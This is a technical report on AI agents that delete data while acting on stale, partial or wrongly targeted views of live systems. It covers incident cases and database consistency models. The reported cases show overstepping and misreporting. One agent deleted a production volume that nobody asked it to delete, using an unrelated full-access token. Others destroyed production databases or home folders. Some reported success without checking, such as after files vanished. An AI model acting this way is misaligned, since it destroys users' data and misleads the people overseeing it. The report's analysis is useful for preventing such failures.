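# Irreversible actions by AI agents on outdated or partial views of a live system

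## Observations, premises and irreversible actions

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it read files, run commands, query databases and call a cloud provider's interface. Each request is a tool call. Engineers use agents to restart servers, change access rights, clean up storage and rewrite code. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the 998,481 tool calls sampled in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). An agent acts on what it last read, but other people and programs usually work on the same systems at the same time. The system may have changed since the agent read it, or the agent may have seen only part of it. If the agent mistakenly deletes something that has no backup, nobody can repair the mistake, and there are recorded cases of this.

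Programmers encountered this problem in file systems and databases decades ago, and much of their vocabulary applies to agents. Agents make the problem worse mainly because they take so long between reading the system's state and acting on it.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model a prompt with instructions and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing a directory. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating until the model gives a final answer. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The runtime is the software around the model, which carries out the calls and can also record, check or refuse them.

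Codex keeps the old prompt as an exact prefix of the new one so that the provider can reuse earlier computation. A tool result from step 3 is therefore still in the prompt, word for word, at step 300. When a setting changes during a session, Codex where possible appends a message about the change instead of editing earlier ones. Once the prompt grows too long, the runtime replaces it with a shorter list of items representing the conversation. This summary could easily keep a fact but omit when the agent read it.

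An observation is a copy, returned to the agent by a tool at one moment. The authoritative state is what is true in the system when an action takes effect, and nothing in the loop keeps the observation matched to it. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *CoAgent* that if someone changes a value after an agent has read it, the agent goes on using the old value at every later step until it reads again or the runtime notifies it. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) constructed a small example in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*. An agent read the configuration of a shop that offered free shipping on orders of 100 or more, and the threshold was then lowered to 50 without the agent seeing the edit. When the user asked whether an order of 60 would ship free, the agent wrongly answered no.

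### An artifact with no references

A deletion is a better test case than a wrong answer about shipping, which does little harm. The example from here on is a deletion from *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the safety conditions of sixteen infrastructure operations.

A storage artifact is a file that one job produced and other jobs may use, such as a compiled program or a dataset. It becomes an orphan when nothing refers to it any more, and deleting orphans is routine housekeeping. The agent reads the artifact's record, which shows that it has zero references, has not been deleted and is at version 17. While the model works out its next step, another worker sets up a job that needs the artifact and registers a reference to it, and the agent then issues the delete.

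A premise is a condition that must hold for a particular action to be safe and justified. This deletion has four:

- nothing refers to the artifact;
- nobody has deleted it already;
- policy permits the deletion;
- the artifact sits in the environment that the task concerns.

The first three follow Zheng and colleagues' contract for the operation, which also requires an intact record. The fourth is added here because an agent can satisfy the other three while acting in the wrong place.

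The premises have to hold at the commit, the moment the effect becomes permanent, so whether the deletion is an error depends on which operation commits first. If the deletion commits a second before the worker tries to add its reference, all four premises hold and the deletion is correct. The worker then has to do without the artifact or rebuild it. If the reference commits first, the deletion destroys data that a job depends on. The agent's observation, reasoning and command are the same in both cases.

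### Replicas, caches and version numbers

Liu and colleagues call an observation stale when a fresh read of the same resource would return something different. That test is slightly too weak for a deletion, because the fresh read may itself come from an outdated copy. Large systems keep many copies of their data, including replicas and caches. A replica is a copy of a database on another machine, which the system updates from the original, often a little late. A cache is a temporary copy that a program keeps so that it doesn't have to read the original each time.

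Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, caches its state in layers. According to *Reasoning about modern datacenter infrastructures using partial histories* (Sun, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), one strongly consistent store holds the state of the cluster, several API servers each cache it, and most other components cache what the API servers send them. The designers accepted this because the central store would otherwise become a bottleneck. How far a read may lag behind the store depends on the storage system's consistency model, which defines what reads are allowed to return. In this report, an observation is stale if it no longer matches the authoritative state, even if a second read would return the same result.

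A version number is a label that the system changes whenever someone writes to a resource. An agent that read version 17 and now finds version 18 can tell that a write happened in between, but not whether it mattered. In the examples that Zheng and colleagues give, a note in an audit field and a failed validation both move a record from 17 to 18. A change that matters can also leave the version number the same. In their test database, references are stored in a separate table, so a new reference leaves the artifact's record at version 17.

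### Four faults

Accounts of agent failures often fail to distinguish four faults that need different remedies. The obvious remedy, reading the system's state again, works reliably for only one of them.

A stale observation is one that was correct when it was made but no longer is. Lyu and colleagues recorded a clear example on a live Kubernetes cluster. A faulty release had left several services running a bad image (a packaged copy of their software). Agent A had to find and repair all of them. Agent B had to prepare a canary for one of the services, a trial copy that would later take a small share of live traffic. A listed the services and found three to repair. At 4.5 seconds B read which image its service was using, and at 6.1 seconds it created the canary with the same image. At 8.2 seconds A repaired the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the canary was still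 on the bad image. A's list was complete when A read it but out of date by the time A used it. B's reading was still correct when B created the canary and went stale two seconds later, when A made its repairs, and nothing prompted B to go back and correct the canary. A's closing check showed the canary, but A judged it to be outside the incident.

A partial view omits some of the state that determines whether an action is safe, even if the observation is current. An agent has a partial view if it reads only an artifact's own record when the system keeps references elsewhere, or if it reads only the first page of a long list. Reading the same record again does not reveal the missing state. An agent can also miss changes that happen between reads. Sun and colleagues describe a Kubernetes program that releases a unit's storage once it sees a deletion mark on that unit. If the mark appears and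 the unit disappears between two reads, the program never sees the mark and never releases the storage.

Inconsistent views are observations that could not all have been true at one moment, or that differ between observers. In a Kubernetes bug from the same paper, the system had moved a unit of work from one machine to another. One API server had the change, but a second had missed it after losing its connection to the central store. The first machine restarted, read its assigned work from the second server, and started the unit again, so two copies ran under one name. The fresh read caused the damage because it returned an older state than the machine had already read.

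In the last fault, the agent's view is accurate but describes the wrong target. The agent mistakes the production environment for a test environment, or reads from one and writes to the other. Everything it has read may be true and current. It can query the test environment ten times and correctly find zero references to an artifact each time, while the production artifact of the same name has forty.

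The faults also combine. *Automatic Reliability Testing for Cluster Management Controllers* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that feeds old or incomplete states to the programs that manage Kubernetes clusters. One of these programs manages MongoDB databases and deletes a database's storage when it finds a deletion mark. The testers shut a database down, created a new one under the same name, and connected the program to an API server that still showed the first database's deletion mark. The program deleted the live database's storage because it acted on a stale mark and identified the database only by name. Comparing unique identifiers would have prevented the deletion. No language model was involved, so not every such failure can be blamed on one.

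### The check-use gap

The check-use gap is the time between checking a premise and the action taking effect, during which the premise can become false. Security researchers call the resulting race time of check to time of use, or TOCTOU. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the textbook case, in which a privileged program checks that a user may access the file at some path and then opens that path. Between the two steps, an attacker makes the path point to another file. Operating systems address this by letting a program keep a reference to the file itself instead of its path, or by combining the check and the use in one call. An agent using a web page cannot combine the two steps this way or freeze the page while the model reasons. If an advertisement loads over the button the agent has chosen, the click lands on the advertisement.

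For ordinary programs, the gap between reading data and committing a change is tiny. *Position* (2026), which argues for concurrency control among agents, contrasts database transactions that finish in microseconds with model inference that takes seconds to minutes. Lyu and colleagues put transactions at milliseconds, which still makes inference a thousand or more times slower. A database can also lock what a transaction has read, or give the transaction a fixed snapshot, for the short time it needs. An agent usually has neither. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) points out that nothing locks the data while the agent runs inference between reading and committing, and that rechecking the data adds significant overhead.

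The length of an agent's turn, from when it starts work until it stops, is only a rough proxy for the gap between an observation and the action based on it. In early 2026, the median turn in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes a few months earlier. The agent may read something just before acting on it, or act on something from several turns earlier, since the history carries over.

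Waiting for a person's approval can greatly widen the gap between observation and commit. According to LangChain's documentation for LangGraph, a framework for building agents, a run that reaches an approval step saves its state and "waits indefinitely" for someone to resume it. If the agent asks on Friday evening and an engineer approves on Monday, the agent may commit seconds after the approval, but it is acting on a three-day-old observation. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) therefore counts an approval's age from the observation. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives a simple example: someone correctly approves the payment of an invoice, but the company blocks the vendor before the payment runs.

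Memory across sessions can extend the gap between observation and action to weeks. An agent that stored the note "this artifact is unused" in March may retrieve it in May, in a new conversation that contains no trace of the original read. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes how an unverified assumption at step two becomes the basis for every later step. When the assumption is stored as a note, those later steps can include actions in other sessions.

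The age of an observation is still a poor measure of danger. Shraga and colleagues took actions from five simulated control systems, held each action fixed, and tested whether a rule-based checker would give the same verdict eight time steps later. The verdict changed in 5.3% of cases in one system and 48.4% in another. In the second system the rate was near 48% after a single step and hardly moved after that; in a third it climbed from 16.5% to 32.7%. These verdicts depend on numeric thresholds in simulators with time steps of different lengths, so the percentages don't transfer to deletions, though the pattern probably does. The danger depends on how fast the particular premise can change, and a reference count on a busy store can change in less time than the model takes to write its next sentence.

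### What can be undone

A wrong view does lasting harm only if an action based on it can't be undone. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions by whether they can be undone. It borrows from the saga pattern, a 1987 design for long database transactions that pairs each step with a second step to compensate for it.

A reversible action has an exact inverse that returns the system to its earlier state. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) classifies a change inside a database transaction as reversible if the runtime can still roll it back. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a second action can repair the result to an acceptable degree. For example, an agent that stops a running server can start it again, but the requests that failed in the meantime stay failed. An irreversible action has no such repair, or only an impractical one. Zhai and colleagues give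 the example of deleting unique data without a backup. They add that once the action has run, no improvement in the model makes repair easier, and only different tools or a different order of work can.

The command alone is often not enough to determine its class. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is acting must be able to write it back without another person's help. And no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A backup of the artifact that only the storage team can reach doesn't meet the second requirement. Even with a good backup, the third isn't met if a customer's job has already run without the artifact and delivered wrong results.

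Undoing an action also has a check-use gap, because a saved copy is an old observation. In file tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring the whole saved file brought back the original contents but erased what a colleague had written since the copy was saved. In their database tests, removing a table the agent had created also removed a row someone else had added, and the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent began.

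Irreversible calls seem to be rare. Anthropic put them at 0.8% of its sample, which is still about 8,000 calls. Claude classified each call on its own, without seeing the system behind it. Waghmare and Sufi counted tools instead of calls and placed 115 of 536 in their most severe class, which also covers tools that disclose information to outsiders. The two figures are compatible if agents mostly call tools that only read. But the tool labels are uncertain. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 of the tools with AI assistance, the ratings matched the draft label for 75 and were more severe for 67.

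Whether deleting the artifact is reversible depends on the storage service. If the service keeps deleted files for thirty days and the agent's operator can restore them, the deletion is reversible for thirty days, or at least until a job fails because the file is missing. In the example, the deletion is irreversible because the service keeps no deleted files and the artifact is the only copy.

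## Recorded cases of destructive actions on a wrong view

The best-documented recent case is an October 2025 outage at Amazon that involved no AI. An automatic clean-up deleted a configuration that was still in use, and Amazon's cloud services in Northern Virginia took more than fourteen hours to recover fully. The AI agent cases that follow are mostly based on accounts by the people who lost data or by the companies whose tools deleted it.

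### The DynamoDB outage, October 2025

DynamoDB is a database service on which many other Amazon services depend. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the software that maintains these DNS records. One component, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan for each endpoint (a named address that customers connect to), listing the machines that should receive its traffic. Three copies of a second component, the Enactor, run independently of one another. Each picks up the latest plan and works through the endpoints one by one, replacing the old plan with the new.

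On the night of 19 October, one Enactor checked once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the one already in place. It then met unusually long delays and had to retry several endpoints. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every endpoint. By the time the first Enactor reached the main regional endpoint, its check was long out of date, and it overwrote the newer plan with its old one.

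Applying the old plan might have done little harm by itself, because the plan still contained addresses and a later update could have replaced it. But the second Enactor had just finished its round, and an Enactor ends each round by starting a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. The clean-up selected plans by age. Old plans are normally out of use, but this one had just gone live. Deleting it removed every IP address for the regional endpoint and left the system in a state where no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

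From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs that looked up DynamoDB's public address in the region could not connect. Engineers traced the fault to DNS in 50 minutes and had restored the records by 2:25 a.m., but by then the software that manages Amazon's rental servers had lost its leases on the physical machines. It tried to renew so many at once that the renewals timed out. Later that morning, a health checker began removing working load balancers from service. Its checks were failing because Amazon had put new servers into use before their network settings had reached them. This was the outage's second set of removals based on a wrong view, although these were automatically reversed when the next check passed.

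The first Enactor acted on a stale observation. The clean-up's fault is closer to a partial view, since a plan's age doesn't show whether anything is using it. Comparing the two plans' ages again as part of the write to the endpoint would have stopped the whole sequence. The Enactors already made each change in a transaction, which kept two of them from mixing their plans on one endpoint, but they compared ages outside that transaction. Excess permissions weren't the cause, because replacing and deleting plans was the Enactors' job. AWS switched off both components worldwide and promised to fix the race condition before turning them on again.

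### A course platform destroyed through Terraform, February 2026

Terraform is a tool that creates and removes cloud resources according to written configuration. It lists the resources it manages in a state file. If a resource isn't in the file, Terraform acts as though it doesn't exist.

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data and machine-learning engineering. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), he describes using Claude Code to set up a second website in the same cloud account as the first. Claude Code ran Terraform on a new computer that didn't have the state file, Terraform's record of the resources it manages, so Terraform proposed to create a long list of resources that already existed. Grigorev noticed the list and stopped the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. This first error came from a partial view of the system and destroyed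 nothing.

Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicates with Amazon's own command-line tool and delete only those. While it worked, he fetched an archive containing the old state file from the previous computer and gave it to the agent for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which Grigorev didn't notice. It then said it would use Terraform's destroy command because this would be "cleaner and simpler". Both assumed that Terraform would remove the duplicates, based on the earlier state file, which had recorded what Terraform created that evening. But the file that replaced it described the production system.

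The command removed the database, the network, the load balancers and the rest of the platform, along with the database's automated snapshots. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, with 1,943,200 rows in one table. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

The error in this case was targeting the wrong resources. The old file described production accurately enough for Terraform to destroy it, so the file's age did not cause the damage. The case resembles the file-path race from the previous section. Reading the list of resources to be destroyed would have exposed the error, just as reading the earlier list had exposed the first error.

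Fortune (2026) attributed the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop that caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. This account misleadingly merges two steps, because the missing file led to the duplicates and the file's return led to the deletion. Permissions also mattered, since the agent was running in a mode that skips permission requests, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Grigorev. Claude had also advised keeping the two projects separate, but Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month. Backups that Terraform didn't manage would have made the loss much less frightening, and Grigorev has since added them.

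### PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, an agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a disk hosted by the cloud provider Railway. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

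The agent assumed that the deletion would affect only staging. It later explained that it had guessed, without checking whether other environments shared the volume or reading Railway's documentation. The volume held the production database. A single call deleted the database in nine seconds, along with the backups that PocketOS could reach. The company restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

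The agent again had the wrong target, and a query for the environments and services that used that volume would have revealed this. It acted on another false premise too, since nobody had asked it to delete anything.

The agent's written "confession" made the case famous, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model that explains an earlier action produces new text from the transcript. In a Hacker News thread about a different agent's apology, reproduced by frontpage, one reader argued that such answers are only role-play. Another replied that the model can at least reread the log, which may be too long for a person to read. On either view, the agent's admission that it guessed is an interpretation of the log. The deletion itself has better support, because Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* confirms the call and the production volume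 from Railway's side.

Excess permissions contributed at least as much to the damage as the agent's wrong guess. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created it to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. With a token limited to staging, the same guess would have produced an error message. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited in this way. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process of creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

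Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane says Railway kept them in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab says the deletion made them look unavailable and that Railway also keeps copies offsite for disasters. Railway eventually recovered the database, as Tom's Hardware also reported, but the customer could not undo the deletion with its own tools and had good reason to consider it irreversible. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours before carrying them out, and after the incident the company applied the same delay to the call the agent had used.

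### A production database used as scratch space, July 2026

A developer who was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database. The agent had permission to run commands and fix problems in the database's structure. The developer described the incident on Reddit, and Antipov (2026) recounts it in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian news report whose title quotes the agent's admission, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame."

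The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of databases. To compare two versions of a structure, Prisma can use a shadow database, a disposable one that it empties and then rebuilds by replaying the project's recorded changes. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database to use as the shadow database. Antipov's explanation is that the agent mistook production for a temporary environment. The agent could also have issued the same command knowing that the database was live but not that Prisma empties a shadow database, since the subcommand's name, "diff", doesn't suggest that it deletes data. The published account doesn't establish which mistake the agent made.

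Prisma's reset emptied all 22 tables of a database that held real content, removing users, reviews, nearly 130 entries about software tools and 21 comparison setups. Prisma then rebuilt the structure from an outdated folder of recorded changes. The folder had no record of two tables, for blog posts and access keys, so those tables disappeared entirely. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild and refill parts of the site.

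The main fault was a wrong target, and the outdated folder made the result worse. Comparing the shadow database's address with the one the website was using would have caught the error before anything ran. A current folder would have saved the structure of the two missing tables but none of the content. Here too, permissions were much of the problem, since the agent could write to production without anyone's confirmation.

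Prisma describes another case in which a request to add one field ended with 87 dropped tables. The project's configuration file pointed at production, and according to Prisma, "nothing in the tool knew or checked". The company adds that its own error messages named the option that would bypass a warning, and that agents tend to follow such hints. This admission deserves some weight because Prisma has an interest in defending its product.

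### The home folder mistaken for a temporary one, July 2026

On most computers, a variable called HOME holds the path to the user's folder, which stores their documents and settings. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that its model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on the findings.

In the most common pattern, the model tried to point HOME to a temporary folder and later, relying on that earlier command, deleted what it took to be the temporary folder. It actually deleted the user's real home folder and its contents. Sottiaux doesn't explain how this happened. The change may have applied only to the shell session in which the model made it, so a later command in a new session still used the original value. Printing the full path immediately before the deletion, in the same session, would have exposed the mistake.

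As in the Terraform case, a short name referred to something other than what the agent intended. How much the mistake could destroy depended on the agent's permissions. OpenAI said the deletions happened "most commonly" when users had given Codex full access and turned off its sandbox, which otherwise restricts what the agent's commands can reach. Some deletions may therefore have had other causes. OpenAI has an interest in stressing the users' settings, but it also had several reports to compare, which no individual victim had.

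### A folder that never existed, July 2025

Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, on some experimental files. Gupta asked it to rename the current folder and move the files into a new one. The agent assumed the new folder existed because it had issued the command to create it. Vanlightly, who read the transcript, concludes in *Remediation* that the command had failed. The agent then moved the files, and afterwards neither it nor Gupta could find them.

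How the files disappeared remains unclear. Gupta's explanation was that Windows treats a move to a nonexistent folder as a renaming, so each file overwrote the one before. Gupta also wrote that the analysis relied on AI help and almost no knowledge of the Windows command line. In the thread on frontpage, one reader pointed out that Windows refuses to move several files at once onto a single file name. Another noted that the overwriting should have left one file with the new folder's name, but the listing showed none. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* repeats the overwriting explanation, marked as alleged, based on one press report.

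However that dispute is resolved, the agent had a partial view because it knew which command it had sent but had not looked at the result. Listing the new folder before moving anything would have shown that it didn't exist. After the moves, the agent listed the old folder, found it empty and reported success. The old folder would have been empty whether the files had arrived safely or been destroyed.

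Broad permissions don't explain this loss. The agent said it could not search outside the project folder, and one reader suspected that the same restriction had stopped it from creating the new folder. The loss would have been trivial if there had been a copy of the files.

### What the reports can't tell

In four of the five agent cases, the agent acted on the wrong target, and the clearest case of a stale observation involves a system without a language model. These cases don't show that agents rarely do harm through stale observations, because that kind of harm is easier to miss. When an agent deletes the wrong database, a website goes down and somebody investigates within minutes. When it overwrites a colleague's edit from ten minutes earlier, the colleague may never notice, or may blame a bad merge. The faulty canary in the Kubernetes test by Lyu and colleagues could have gone unnoticed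 in the same way. Reconstructing a race between two processes also takes good logs, which Amazon had but most people who post about a lost database don't.

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer had two volumes attached at the same place, tried to resolve the conflict with the same deletion call, and deleted the one with the production data. The customer asked for help in *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum. In a duplicate thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the call deleted volumes permanently and at once, and that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. The customer did not mention an agent. The loss was similar to PocketOS's and the platform's weakness was the same, but the case got less publicity, probably because there was no agent's confession to quote.

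The people who write these accounts also have something at stake. Crane was consulting lawyers when the PocketOS post appeared, and Abdelwahab's reply promotes Railway's own tools for agents. Some original accounts have since disappeared, including Gupta's post and the Reddit post behind TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* (2026), which reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The cause of that deletion hasn't been established, so it can't be assigned to any of the four faults.

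Above all, the reports can't show how often agents take destructive actions on a wrong view of a system. Calculating a rate would require the total number of destructive actions that agents attempted, including those that went well and those that were quietly repaired from a backup. Anthropic's count of irreversible calls doesn't show how many were mistakes. The reports also can't show whether agents make such errors more often than engineers doing the same work. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security software, including a product called Agent Guardian, so its count is useful mainly as a list of further cases to investigate.

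## What a read guarantees under each consistency model

An agent asks how many references an artifact has, and the storage system returns zero. What the agent may conclude depends on the system's consistency model, and the models treat this timeline differently:

- 12:00:00: the store confirms a worker's new reference to the artifact, which had none before;
- 12:00:02: the agent asks for the reference count and gets a reply within a second;
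- 12:00:30: the agent's delete takes effect.

### Linearizability

A linearizable read must return one here. Herlihy and Wing's *Linearizability* requires every operation to appear to take effect at a single instant between its request and its reply. The worker's write took effect before the store confirmed it, so every read that starts after that confirmation must reflect it. If the write and the read had overlapped, either answer would have been correct.

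Now suppose the worker registers the reference at 12:00:10 instead. The agent requests the reference count at 12:00:02 and correctly gets zero, because the artifact had no references at some instant before the reply. By 12:00:30 it has one, and the delete destroys data that a job needs. A linearizable read guarantees nothing about what happens after the reply. Making the delete linearizable doesn't help either, because the read and the delete still take effect at separate instants, and the worker's write falls between them.

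The agent's view can be wrong because the copy it reads lags behind the latest writes, or because the system changes between the reply and the delete. A stronger read removes only the lag. Suppose workers register references to the artifact at random, once an hour on average, and the agent deletes it 30 seconds after reading. The chance that a reference arrives in those 30 seconds is about 0.8%. Reading from a copy that lags by a tenth of a second adds about 0.003 percentage points, but a copy that lags by ten minutes raises the total to 16%. Stronger reads therefore help a lot when copies are far behind, but with a 30-second delay before the delete, no read can bring the risk below 0.8%.

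### Causal consistency and session guarantees

Many systems don't offer linearizable reads everywhere, because keeping distant replicas synchronized slows the system down and can make it unavailable when the network fails. Causal consistency preserves only the order of cause and effect. If someone could have made write B because of write A, anyone who sees B must also see A.

Suppose a worker registers a reference to an artifact at 12:00:00 and one second later adds "job 7 uses this artifact" to a task list in the same store. Under causal consistency, if the agent has read that entry, its count of references at 12:00:02 must include the new one. Otherwise the count may still be zero, even an hour later. From a count of zero, the agent can conclude only that nothing it has already read from the store depends on a reference missing from the count.

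The guarantee covers only what passes through the store. If an engineer registers a reference and then mentions it to the agent in a chat, the store has no record connecting the message to the write, so the agent's read may still return zero references. This is a serious limitation for agents, which get much of their information from prompts, tickets and other tools.

Session guarantees cover a single client's sequence of operations. *Session Guarantees for Weakly Consistent Replicated Data*, by Terry, Demers and colleagues, defines four. Under "read your writes", a client's reads reflect its own earlier writes. Under "monotonic reads", a later read never omits a write that an earlier read included. The other two, "writes follow reads" and "monotonic writes", control the order in which the client's writes spread to the replicas.

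Suppose the agent removes an old reference at 11:59:59, and the worker adds a new one at 12:00:00. Under "read your writes", the agent's count at 12:00:02 must reflect the removal but may miss the addition, so the count may be zero. The agent can conclude only that the count reflects its own change, not that it reflects anyone else's.

Under monotonic reads, if an agent reads one reference and then zero, someone has removed a reference. Without this guarantee, the second read may have come from a replica that was further behind.

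Session guarantees last only as long as the session. If every tool call starts a new program with a new connection, the store may treat each call as a separate client, and the guarantees would not carry over from one call to the next. To keep them, the runtime would have to continue the same session across calls. It might not need the same guarantee for every read. *Tunable Causal Consistency* (Jiang, Wei and Huang, 2022) proposes a store in which the client chooses a session guarantee for each operation, so a runtime could request a stronger guarantee for a read before a deletion than for a routine status check.

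### Bounded staleness and eventual consistency

Bounded staleness limits how far a read may lag. With a limit of five seconds, the count at 12:00:02 may miss the reference from 12:00:00, but a count at 12:00:06 must include it. A count of zero means that it missed no reference more than five seconds old. The agent's own delay adds 28 seconds, so its information could be 33 seconds old when it deletes.

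Some systems limit staleness by number of versions instead of seconds. With a single writer, for instance, a store can spread its writes so that no replica is more than k versions behind. That suits a news feed but not a deletion, because even a single missed version may be the one that added a reference to the item being deleted.

Eventual consistency sets no limit on how stale a read can be. The store guarantees only that, if writes stop, reads will eventually return the latest version. The agent may get a reference count of zero at 12:00:02 and again at one o'clock, and that count may date from the artifact's creation, before anything referred to it. The agent can therefore be certain only that the artifact once had no references, which is true of nearly every artifact.

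### The chance of missing a write

Eventually consistent stores usually return much fresher data than they guarantee. *Probabilistically Bounded Staleness for Practical Partial Quorums* (Bailis, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2012) calculates how often reads from these stores return old data.

Suppose a store keeps N replicas of each item. It confirms a write once W replicas have it, and it answers a read from R replicas, returning the newest version among them. Just after the write, N − W replicas still lack it. A read misses the write only if all R of its replicas come from that group. If the store picks replicas at random, the chance is the number of ways to choose R replicas from those without the write, divided by the number of ways to choose R from all N:

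C(N − W, R) / C(N, R)

With three replicas this gives:

| R (read) | W (written) | Calculation | Chance of missing the write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | C(2,1) / C(3,1) | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1 | C(2,2) / C(3,2) | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2 | C(1,2) / C(3,2) | 0 |

If a read waits for responses from R of the N replicas and a write waits for W, the chance of a stale read is zero whenever R + W is greater than N, because the two groups of replicas must then overlap. In 2012 the database Cassandra used three replicas with R = W = 1 by default, while Riak, another database, used R = W = 2.

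If an agent reads twice from independently chosen replicas, with three replicas and R = W = 1, both reads miss the latest write with probability 4/9, provided it hasn't spread in the meantime. A single read that queries two different replicas misses it with probability 1/3. If the software always sends the agent to the same replica, the second read adds nothing.

The formula gives the chance that a read misses the write just after it happens. Stores like Cassandra keep sending the write to the remaining replicas, so the chance falls quickly and the formula becomes an upper bound. Using delays from production systems, Bailis and colleagues estimated how long a reader must wait for a 99.9% chance of seeing a write. They estimated 45.5 milliseconds in one system with spinning disks, 1.85 milliseconds with solid-state drives, and 202 milliseconds in another system.

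These waits are much shorter than the seconds or minutes an agent spends on inference, so on a healthy store most of the danger comes from changes after the read. But the estimates assume that messages arrive at their usual speed, and a replica cut off from the others can stay out of date for as long as the fault lasts.

R = W = 2 guarantees only that a read won't miss a write the store confirmed before the read began. While a write is still spreading between replicas, one read may find it and the next may miss it, so overlapping read and write quorums alone don't make a store linearizable. The guarantee also doesn't cover a reference that arrives after the read.

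### Several objects and write skew

So far the agent has read a single count. The test database of Zheng and colleagues stores references separately from the artifact's record, so the agent must read both to delete the artifact safely. Even if each read is linearizable, the two results may reflect the database at different moments.

A database transaction is a group of reads and writes that commit together or not at all. Under snapshot isolation, each transaction reads from a snapshot, the committed state of the whole database at one moment. When the transaction tries to commit, the database rejects it if any row it changed has also been changed by another transaction since the snapshot.

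That rule still lets through the very error in the example. The worker checks that the artifact exists and adds a reference, while the agent checks that there are no references and deletes the artifact:

| Step | Worker's transaction | Agent's transaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads the artifact's record: not deleted | |
| 2 | | reads the reference table: no references |
| 3 | adds a row to the reference table | |
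| 4 | | marks the artifact's record as deleted |
| 5 | commits | commits |

Both transactions read a complete and consistent snapshot and followed the rules, but the database now holds a reference to a deleted artifact. It found no conflict because the transactions changed different rows. Database researchers call this write skew. Each transaction makes a change that would be safe alone, but that change invalidates a condition the other relied on.

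Serializability rules out write skew because the result must match that of running the transactions one at a time, in some order. If the worker runs first, the agent finds a reference and keeps the artifact. If the agent runs first, the worker finds the artifact deleted and gets an error. Neither order leaves a reference to a deleted artifact, so a serializable database has to abort one of the two transactions.

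Under serializability, the equivalent serial order need not match real time, so a read-only transaction may return an old state, as if it had run earlier. Strict serializability prevents this by requiring the order to respect real time. More importantly, both guarantees treat each transaction as a unit and don't cover the gap between transactions. If an agent reads the references in one tool call and deletes the artifact in another, the database usually runs two separate transactions, and the worker can register a reference between the two. The database can guarantee that the artifact is still unreferenced when it is deleted only if the transaction that deletes it also checks the references.

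### Reads in Kubernetes

Kubernetes offers several of these guarantees side by side, and a client may get a weak one without noticing. Each object carries a version number, called its resourceVersion. A client can also put a version into its read request, and the API documentation of Kubernetes defines what may come back:

| Version in the request | What the server may return | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
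| none | the most recent state | linearizable read |
| "0" | any cached state, possibly older than one the client has already seen | eventual consistency |
| a known version, as a minimum | that version or anything newer | session guarantees, if the client supplies the version of its last read or write |
| a known version, exactly | the state at that version, or an error | snapshot |

Versions are comparable only between objects of the same type, so an agent that has seen a new workload can't use the workload's version to request a list of storage volumes that is at least as recent. An object's version also marks the object's last change, not how fresh the reply is. An artifact at version 17 looks the same in a current reply and in one from an hour-old cache.

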